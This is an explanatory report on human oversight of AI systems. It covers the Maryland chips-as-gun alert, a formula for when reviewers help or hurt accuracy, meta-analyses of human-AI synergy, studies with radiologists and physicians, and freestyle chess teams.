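# Human oversight of AI systems and how the interface affects human-machine team performance

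## What a human reviewer is for and how the team is scored

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it and has the authority and the means to change what it does or what follows from its output. For example, radiologists check the findings of scan-reading software, and tutors read students' conversations with a chatbot. Many organisations deploy AI only if someone oversees it, and European Union law requires oversight for high-risk systems. This report calls anyone who does this work a reviewer. A reviewer can catch the system's errors, but can also miss them or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

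At a school in Maryland, one group of human reviewers missed an AI system's error and another caught it within minutes. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, and had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school district had connected its security cameras to Omnilert, a program that searches video for objects resembling firearms, and it flagged Allen as possibly holding a gun. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that monitoring staff at the company that makes Omnilert looked at the image, agreed and forwarded the alert. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert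 anyway to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

The principal did not notice the cancellation until after the police had told her that the grounds were clear. She had opened the alert from a text message on her phone, watched the video and enlarged the image. In a report quoted by The Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that zooming in this way "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message".

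### What oversight has to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller working definition, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the role and trained the person for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, not merely because a person is present.

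Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies faulty output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person intervenes when the output is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

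Most review of machine output is error detection, which Gaube and colleagues say is effective only under three conditions. The errors must be detectable, the reviewer must be able to detect them, and the available interventions must work. At Kenwood the error was detectable, since the district's staff saw it within two minutes. The company's monitors had passed the same alert shortly before, so the ability to detect the error varied between groups of reviewers. The third condition failed because the cancellation, though correct, did not stop the police response.

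The same arrangement does not meet even the first condition for the opposite error, a missed gun, because the reviewers see only what the software flags. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert over such a miss. No court has yet established the allegation.

Oversight also rarely consists only of people checking single outputs. Gaube and colleagues call this checking real-time oversight, and add a systemic layer, where developers or managers look for patterns over many cases and change the system or the procedure, and a compliance layer, where officials enforce rules and contracts. After the Kenwood incident, the inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff read them in the Omnilert app, where everyone sees the same format.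 These changes address how a correct judgment failed to get through, not anyone's ability to tell a gun from a bag of crisps.

### In the loop and on the loop

Oversight arrangements also differ in whether the process can finish without the person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use this difference to distinguish two common but loosely used terms. A person is in the loop if the process yields no result without their contribution, which is then part of what constitutes the result. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a result by itself and the person can stop, change or override it, which makes their contribution corrective. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

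On a widely used scale of automation, a level 5 program carries out its suggestion only if a manager approves, while a level 6 program goes ahead unless the manager objects within a short time. Although these levels are adjacent, the difference matters when the manager is at lunch, because the level 6 program will act without any human decision. A mandatory sign-off prevents this, even when approval has become routine.

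A person on the loop does not have to watch the system live. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised logs of the chats that 159 students had with an AI learning assistant, and commented on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor found a bad explanation, the student had already read it, so a comment could at best improve later answers. The paper follows Baum and Laux in calling this asynchronous supervision. In synchronous supervision, the person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux also describe anticipatory supervision, in which a person sets limits in advance. For example, a car's emergency brake acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but someone can adjust the distance at which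 it triggers.

The same person can be a gate in one process and a switch in another. Under the Baltimore County procedure, the safety staff are a gate for the official call to the police, which they make only after validating an alert. But they were a switch for the alert itself, which also went to principals and others for information, because they could only send a cancellation afterward. The principal's call bypassed the staff's validation.

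Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared and actually able to intervene, because someone who must click "approve" on every case can do so without looking. The warning is fair, but their usage is narrower than common practice. A radiologist who must sign every report can still reject what the software found, and Gaube and colleagues count such a person as both user and overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have both roles, but they treat the combination as a design problem because someone who helps run a process may lose the distance needed to judge it.

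### Better than whom?

Suppose a radiologist alone reads 80 per cent of a set of scans correctly, and the software alone reads 90 per cent correctly. If the radiologist reaches 86 per cent with the software's help, the result is called augmentation, because the radiologist does better with the software than without it. If the pair reaches 93 per cent, the result is called synergy, because the pair does better than either alone.

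Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call synergy complementarity. A team achieves it if its total error on a common set of cases is smaller than both the person's and the machine's. Experimenters have found this hard to achieve. Augmentation is an easier standard to meet, but it is misleading for anybody deciding whether to keep a reviewer. In the example with 86 per cent, the radiologist does better with the software than without it, but the hospital would get more scans right by using the software alone.

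Two opposite mistakes keep teams from reaching synergy. Overreliance is accepting wrong machine output, as when a radiologist signs a machine's report of "no bleeding" for a scan that shows bleeding. Underreliance is rejecting correct machine output, as when the radiologist dismisses a correct warning.

Both words describe what happened in a case but not why. The monitors who forwarded the Kenwood alert accepted a wrong output, which is overreliance by this definition, but they may still have looked carefully. The company's spokesman later maintained that the object looks like a gun to most people, even those who know what it was. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or on the absence of an alert instead of checking for oneself, is one possible cause of overreliance. A guard who stops watching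 the camera feeds because no alarm has sounded shows automation bias even when there is nothing to see.

### The team-accuracy formula

Three numbers are enough to score a machine and its reviewer. The machine's accuracy, *m*, is the share of cases it gets right by itself. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong machine outputs that the reviewer turns into right ones. The wrong-override rate, *w*, is the share of right machine outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. Overreliance keeps *c* low, and underreliance raises *w*.

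Of all cases, the machine gets a share *m* right, and the reviewer leaves a share 1 − *w* of these intact. It gets a share 1 − *m* wrong, and the reviewer repairs a share *c* of those. Adding the two gives

team accuracy = *m*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *m*)*c* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*c* − *mw*

The reviewer improves on the machine only if the gain (1 − *m*)*c* is larger than the loss *mw*. As long as *w* is above zero, this is the same as

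*c* / *w* > *m* / (1 − *m*)

Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases (*m* = 0.90) and the reviewer wrongly changes one in twenty of its right answers (*w* = 0.05), which loses 45 cases. If the reviewer catches half of the 100 errors (*c* = 0.50), the team gains 50 cases and gets 905 right. If the reviewer catches only 40 (*c* = 0.40), the team gets 895 right, which is worse than the machine alone. Both reviewers are right far more often than wrong when they leave an output unchanged, and both could point to dozens of errors they had caught. But review helps only if the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce, and nobody sees the 45 introduced errors without going back to check.

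The required ratio of *c* to *w* rises steeply as the machine becomes more accurate, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

| Machine accuracy *m* | Errors in 1,000 cases | *c*/*w* must exceed | Limit on *w* for a reviewer who catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 19 | 2.6% |
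| 0.99 | 10 | 99 | 0.5% |

At *m* = 0.99, a reviewer who still changes one in twenty right answers to wrong ones cannot help, because even catching all ten machine errors in 1,000 cases would not make up for the 49 or 50 new ones. An organisation that upgrades the machine but keeps the same review procedure can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even if that person works as well as before.

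Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, which means telling a meaningful signal from noise. In their account, reviewers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A reviewer who acts on weaker evidence will catch more errors, which raises *c*, but will also overturn more right answers, which raises *w*. Demanding stronger evidence lowers both. To raise *c* without raising *w*, the reviewer needs better cues, more skill or more time.

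In a yes-or-no task, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it, but where many answers are possible, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, which does not count towards *c*. A team that passes the break-even point beats the machine alone, but it may still do worse than the reviewer alone. With *m* = 0.70, *c* = 0.50 and *w* = 0.05, the team reaches 81.5 per cent. If the reviewer alone would have reached 85 per cent, there is no synergy.

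### When errors differ in cost

The formula weights all errors equally, but in practice they are seldom equally serious. Suppose that software screens 1,000 head scans, of which 100 show bleeding. It finds 80 of the bleeds, misses 20, and raises 80 false alarms among the 900 clear scans, so it is right in 900 cases. A cautious reviewer then finds 15 of the 20 missed bleeds, but corrects none of the false alarms and sends another 45 patients with clear scans for unnecessary tests. The team is now right in 870 cases, so by raw accuracy the hospital would do better without the reviewer.

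It should probably keep the reviewer. The 15 extra bleeds cost 45 extra false alarms, so the exchange pays whenever a missed bleed does more than three times the harm of a false alarm. If it does fifty times the harm, the total falls from 1,080 units (20 × 50 + 80) to 375 (5 × 50 + 125). In general, if an average correction saves an amount *B* and an average wrong override costs an amount *K*, the reviewer reduces total harm when

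*c* / *w* > (*m* / (1 − *m*)) × (*K* / *B*)

Omnilert defends its product on similar grounds. The system sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", the company said in a statement that appears in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. This policy produces many false alarms. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of what the software flagged, according to the inspector general's figures in Matthews, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. (Not all the rest were plain mistakes, since some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.) The policy makes sense while false alarms do little harm, as when three officials cancel one within two minutes. At Kenwood, the cancellation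 did not stop the response, and armed officers confronted a group of teenagers. The harm an error does depends on what happens after the review as well as on the error itself.

The formula also omits review time. At two minutes a case, checking 1,000 cases takes more than 33 hours. In the example with 905 right answers, the team gets five more right than the machine does alone, so each extra right answer takes six hours and forty minutes of work. That much work may be justified for a cancer diagnosis, but hardly for a product description. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should report both the size of a team's gain and the effort behind it, because a design can gain a little accuracy by exhausting its users.

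They also point out that a team's overall score can improve while its performance gets worse for a particular group of patients or applicants. All such scores can be calculated only in hindsight, because working out *m*, *c* and *w* requires the right answers, which a reviewer does not have while deciding a case.

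## When adding a person improves the result

Experimenters know the right answers to the cases they set, so they can score the person, the machine and the team on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of such experiments. They searched three research databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed the citations to and from every study that qualified. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate the spread of the scores. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many had several conditions or measures. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks. In more than 95 per cent of the set-ups,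 a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g* to put diagnostic accuracy and errors in price forecasts on one scale. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

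On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). The teams therefore showed augmentation but no synergy on average. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because gains were larger in the smaller experiments, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished. The comparison with the better of the person and the AI showed no such pattern.

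Results varied widely around the average. Among the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, 140 showed synergy and 175 did not. Two features of the experiments largely predicted which comparisons showed synergy.

| Comparisons | Number | Team against the better of the two, *g* (95% interval) | Team against people alone, *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
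| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |

In decision tasks, participants chose among options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. Teams did significantly better at creation than at decisions, but the confidence interval for creation includes zero, so the 34 comparisons do not establish synergy between people and AI in those tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work combines parts that need a person's insight with routine parts that a machine does well. Most decision tasks lacked that mixture because the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person then picked one.

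Some features that designers often rely on made no detectable difference. Synergy was about as negative with an explanation of the AI's output (−0.25) as without one (−0.21), and it was the same for experts and non-experts (−0.23). Synergy was less negative when the AI's confidence was displayed (−0.12) than when it wasn't (−0.29), but the difference could be due to chance.

### Knowing when to trust the machine

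The difference between cases where the person was stronger and cases where the machine was stronger is the larger of the two. It also matters more for oversight, because organisations usually automate a task once the machine is good at it. Adding a weaker person makes a strong machine's results worse, as would happen if a team performed somewhere between its two members. Averaging of this kind doesn't explain why a weaker machine lifts a strong person above their own level.

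Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, in which similar participants used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the team 69 per cent. When participants classified pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

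These figures put limits on the correction rate *c* and the wrong-override rate *w*, though they do not determine either exactly. With *m* = 0.73, a reviewer improves on the machine only if *c*/*w* exceeds 2.7. For the hotel reviews, the team-accuracy formula gives 0.27*c* − 0.73*w* = −0.04. Participants must therefore have wrongly overridden between 5.5 per cent of the AI's right answers, if they corrected none of its errors, and 42 per cent, if they corrected all of them. Across this range, *c*/*w* stays below 2.4. For the birds, the same expression equals +0.17, so participants corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode at most 14 per cent of its right answers, which gives a ratio of at least 7.

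The two tasks offered similar room for improvement. If people and AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. A team that always followed whichever member was right would have gained roughly 15 points over the AI on the reviews and 14 points over people on the birds. The actual teams gained nine points on the birds and lost four on the reviews. This comparison assumes independence, but it suggests that the people reading reviews had useful knowledge to add and did not know when to use it.

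That fits Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the machine is wrong. If they are right, the people best able to oversee a system are those who could do its work better than it does, and there are fewer of them as the system improves.

### Newer studies with generative AI

Few of these experiments involved generative AI. The results also seemed to improve over time, from an average of −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, so it remained possible that better tools or experiments would soon produce synergy.

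So far they have not. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using a largely automated pipeline in which AI agents find, screen and read the papers and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

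The second figure rests on far less evidence than the first. Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, and when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. Most researchers still do not measure how well the AI would have done without the person, so nobody can tell whether the person helped. The pipeline may also make mistakes. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the papers it rechecked.

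The newer studies give some support to splitting a task between person and machine. Teams that split the task came closer to synergy than teams in which both worked on all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried this. The newer comparison is exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they tested.

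People and AI may be about equally good at creative work, which leaves room for synergy but does not guarantee it. *AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI were closer in ability at creation than at decisions. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, a meta-analysis of 17 experiments from January 2022 to January 2025, found no significant difference between people's ideas and the models' ideas.

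### Radiologists who had the right information

Professionals also struggle to combine a machine's judgment with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. Each read cases with the image alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI, CheXpert, gave a probability for each possible abnormality. Its developers had trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays, but it had no access to clinical histories.

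The radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought each abnormality was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues set the correct answer by averaging the probabilities that five experienced chest specialists had given for the same case, and counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50 per cent. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so accuracy in this study means agreement with these specialists. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read the same sixty patients' cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

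The radiologists became more accurate on average when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. They could therefore use information that the AI lacked, which a team needs for synergy. Their estimates also moved towards the AI's predictions, but seeing those predictions improved their accuracy only when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of a case and made those who were confident less accurate.

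A perfect reasoner could never lose by getting more information, so Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists departed from one. In simplified form, the model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The weight of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the prediction adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading (*b* < *d*), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image.

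In the model, radiologists who only underweight the AI still gain from it, but those who make the second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, can end up worse off than with no AI. Suppose a radiologist correctly puts the odds of disease at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, because of a faint shadow and a telling history. The AI returns a middling figure that, taken by itself, would be 3-to-1 evidence against disease. If the figure is middling only because the shadow is faint, which the radiologist has already allowed for, it adds nothing and the odds should stay at 9 to 1. A radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence drops to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. One who gives the AI only half its weight (*b* = 0.5) still drops to about 84 per cent.

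The radiologists gave probabilities for several conditions, so the experiment can't be summarized by one *c* and one *w*. But if the AI beats 78 per cent of radiologists and its help leaves their average performance unchanged, most assisted radiologists probably fell short of break-even. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to assign most cases to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to the pair.

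Practice alone may not teach people the best way to use an AI tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in their ordinary clinical work to look for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. They differed greatly in how often they disagreed with the AI, and the differences persisted after years of use. Disagreement does not show who was right, but if all the radiologists had learned the best way to use the tool, their habits would probably have converged.

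### Physicians with a language model

A physician can question a language model and argue with it, which a list of probabilities does not allow. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Graders marked the diagnostic reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (2 points, 95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not use it (95% interval 2 to 30).

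A second trial by much the same team, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), asked 92 physicians to make patient care decisions, such as which test or treatment to choose. Physicians who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who did not (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes more on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone (a difference of −0.9 points), though the interval of −9.0 to 7.2 is too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss.

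The second trial therefore found augmentation but the first did not, and neither found synergy. Scores for reasoning do not show how many of the model's errors the physicians corrected, so *c* and *w* remain unknown. Both trials used written cases and a model from 2023. A stronger model would probably score higher alone, so a physician working with it would need a higher score to show synergy. Whether physicians would also score higher with it depends on whether they take its advice when it is right.

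### Whether reviewers get a chance to learn

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. It records whether participants had practice, how many cases they saw, over how many sessions, and whether they received outcome feedback, meaning that someone told them the right answer afterwards. In a typical study, participants saw 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and they account for 98 of the 370 comparisons.

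Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Berger and colleagues express its strength as a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a model with an effect than one without. Here it was 2.4, which they call tentative. The difference was clearer in studies where the AI explained its output:

| Studies with AI explanations | Comparisons | Synergy, *g* (95% credible interval) |
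|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

In these studies the Bayes factor for feedback was 21, which is fairly strong evidence of an effect. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. An explanation may give people something to learn from, such as which features the AI relies on, but they may need to see how the cases turned out before they can tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. That would also explain why explanations appeared useless on average in the original analysis, since most participants who saw them never learned whether the AI had been right.

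This result comes from comparing 74 different studies, none of which randomly assigned some participants to get feedback and others not, so tasks that come with feedback may simply suit teams better. The positive figure is based on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis, adding each of the other features from the original meta-analysis in turn. The direction of the result stayed the same every time, but they also say that only experiments can establish the cause.

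In three datasets that recorded every decision in order, participants learned to go along with a more accurate AI only when the task gave them informative signals. This learning brings a team closer to the AI's own accuracy. To exceed that accuracy, participants must also learn which of the AI's answers to reject, and there are fewer of these as the AI improves.

At work, feedback is often late, patchy or absent. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient whose scan they judged clear, and a manager who rejects an applicant on a machine's advice does not see how that applicant would have done. An organisation that wants its reviewers to learn has to collect the outcomes and report them back.

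### Whether synergy is the right test

Ferrario and colleagues argue that synergy alone is not enough to decide whether to remove human reviewers, although by that standard many organisations should remove theirs. Synergy is relative, so two poor performers achieve it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. And if a machine makes no errors on a task, no team can achieve synergy, even though a person who passes on the machine's answers is perfectly reliable.

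They propose asking instead when an outsider, such as a patient or a judge, has good reason to believe the team's conclusion. Their answer draws on reliabilism, a philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient with a suspicious mole needs to know that a dermatologist using the software is a dependable way of diagnosing moles, not whether the two together beat the software alone. Evidence of dependability includes a record of past synergy, proper validation of the software, trained staff, regular audits, and someone who answers for mistakes.

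One example is a forensic laboratory that compares voices in recorded calls. The examiner and the software usually agree, and together they are only slightly more accurate than the better of the two. Courts have reason to trust the laboratory because it documents each step, has colleagues review the work, and uses the software only under conditions in which it has been tested. Extra rounds of checking to make the combination slightly more accurate would take up scarce expert time and delay trials, and would add hardly any trust.

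Ferrario and colleagues also give a test for whether a gain is worth its cost. Let Δ be the reduction in error compared with the human or the machine alone, whichever is better, *C* the cost of the interaction, and λ the smallest gain per unit of cost that the institution will accept. Teamwork is worthwhile if Δ − λ*C* is above zero. In the earlier example, a reviewer spends 33 hours and spares the team five errors. Suppose the machine is the better of the two alone, so Δ is five. If the institution wants at least one error fewer for every ten hours of work, λ*C* is 3.3 and it should keep the reviewer. If it could prevent an error in five hours elsewhere, λ*C* is 6.6 and it should move the reviewer there.

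Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone accept part of the objection. In their 2024 analysis, they note that a person may be worth including even if the machine is more accurate on average, provided the person reduces the number of rare but very serious errors. They also consider augmentation a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The machine cannot be used alone in those settings, so the team does not need to outperform it.

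But an organisation that keeps a reviewer for one of these benefits needs evidence that the reviewer provides it. For reliability, the evidence is an error rate measured under the actual conditions of use. For accountability, it must show that the person who answers for a decision had the time, information and authority to change it, since otherwise they only take the blame. The philosophical argument does not remove the need for evidence. Ferrario and colleagues themselves want organisations to document validation, monitoring and the handling of disagreements, and they treat missing evidence of these as a reason to believe the team less.

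Vaccaro told MIT Sloan, for its article *When humans and AI work best together*, that many organisations overestimate how effective their existing human-AI systems are. The article recommends randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Even these comparisons may not show how well a reviewer protects against rare disasters. If one case in 10,000 is catastrophic and a hospital reviews 10,000 cases a year, it would need a decade or more of its own records to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of those cases from one who catches nearly all. To find out sooner, it would have to place known errors of that kind among the real cases.

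## How teams of people and engines played chess from 1998 to 2008

Chess has a long public record of people working with machines. Its rules are fixed, every game ends in a recorded result, and anyone can replay the moves and check them with a stronger program. An engine is a program that plays chess or analyses positions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. For some years afterwards, the best people and the best engines were close enough in strength that it was worth trying them as partners.

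Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help in León, Spain, in 1998, against Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster (the highest title in chess). Each player could consult a chess program of his choice during the game. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that he lost his advantage in calculating tactics, the short forcing sequences that decide many games, because both players now had a machine to do it. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* similarly credits Topalov's efficient use of the engine Fritz in defence.

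An aid that prevents one kind of mistake is most useful to the player who makes that mistake more often, so it can make two unequal players evenly matched. No engine played alone in the match, so the result doesn't show whether either man with his computer played better than the computer would have alone. Kasparov thought the games were far from perfect, partly because the players had little time to consult their computers.

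### Two amateurs with three computers

The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments were eight online events held between 2005 and 2008. Their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, was also developing a chess supercomputer called Hydra. Entrants could use any help they liked, including engines, databases, books and grandmasters. Some entered as a centaur, a team of one or more people and one or more engines in which a person chooses the move. Others let an engine play alone.

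A team called ZackS won the first event in June 2005. It won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7, then the 43-player main tournament with 6.5 out of 8, each time a full point ahead of the field. It then won three knockout matches, the last against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his teammate, another strong player. ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton, a 28-year-old soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator, both from New Hampshire.

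Their American chess ratings were 1685 and 1381, according to their own account in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). ChessBase's earlier news report, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), gives the second rating as 1398. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated *D* points below an opponent expects to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game, so a player rated 1685 would expect less than one point from a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

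ZackS used three ordinary home computers. At each move they picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their experience of similar positions or on agreement among the engines. Stephen and Cramton divided the resulting lines between them. When either found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared different engines' evaluations of it, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also used a database of past games and another that gives the correct result of any ending with five or fewer pieces.

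They did much of their work before the games. They had prepared their openings in depth, and Stephen told ChessBase during the event that he had played over 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server. They said they knew how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they considered their ability to get past the horizon effect a strength. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead, so it can misjudge a position when the decisive event is just beyond that limit. A person can play out a promising line on the screen and start a new search from the end of it, which lets the engine search further along that line than it would alone.

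The method took time, and in very complex positions they did not have enough. In one game of their match against a team called Rentner2, they could not clearly evaluate a knight sacrifice, chose a poor move and soon thought they were probably lost. In the next game they had the better position, but they argued over how to continue and lost the advantage.

### Move 23

The first two games of the final were draws. In the third, ZackS had White and switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their preparation lasted until move 17, and because players gained 15 seconds with every move, they had more time on the clock than at the start. Stephen had prepared a queen move for move 18, but the two checked again and found a better square that prevented a rook from joining Black's defence.

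At move 23 almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move, h3, first. ZackS considered it for some time, then moved their queen back to the centre instead. They thought Black's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and that after their queen move he would have to move his own queen first. He did so, and they played h3 on the next move. Four moves later Fritz 8 still rated Black's position as slightly better. By move 34 nearly any engine would rate the position as winning for White, and Dobrov eventually resigned.

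The win does not prove that they were right to override the engines. If the queen move was better than h3, they corrected an error; if it was worse, they made an error that their opponent failed to exploit. The two moves may also have been equally good, especially as ZackS played both. Stephen thought that Black might already have been lost in practice at move 18. If so, his opening preparation contributed more to the win than the pair's decision at move 23. They drew the fourth game and took the match 2.5–1.5, so this win decided the title.

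### Kasparov's conclusion

Kasparov concluded from the tournament that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He thought ZackS's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions outweighed the grandmasters' understanding and the other entrants' hardware.

Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If all 43 players in the main tournament had been equally strong and had drawn half their games, each would have expected 4 points out of 8, with a standard deviation of about 1. The highest score would then average about 6.2 points, so a score of 6.5 is not remarkable by itself. But ZackS had already won the qualifier. Against equally strong players, they would have had about a 1 in 43 chance of also winning the main tournament and a 1 in 8 chance of then winning three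 matches, or about a 1 in 340 chance of doing both.

It is harder to say which of their skills mattered. ZackS differed from a typical grandmaster's team in how they divided the work, compared engines and prepared openings, and in their experience of engine play. Stephen was a weak player at ordinary chess, but not at chess with engines. The tournament gives only one result for all these differences together, and Kasparov's term "process" covers all of them. Which skills mattered is important to anyone who wants to copy the team, because another pair could adopt the rule of three candidate moves in an afternoon but could not gain the experience of 10,000 engine games that quickly.

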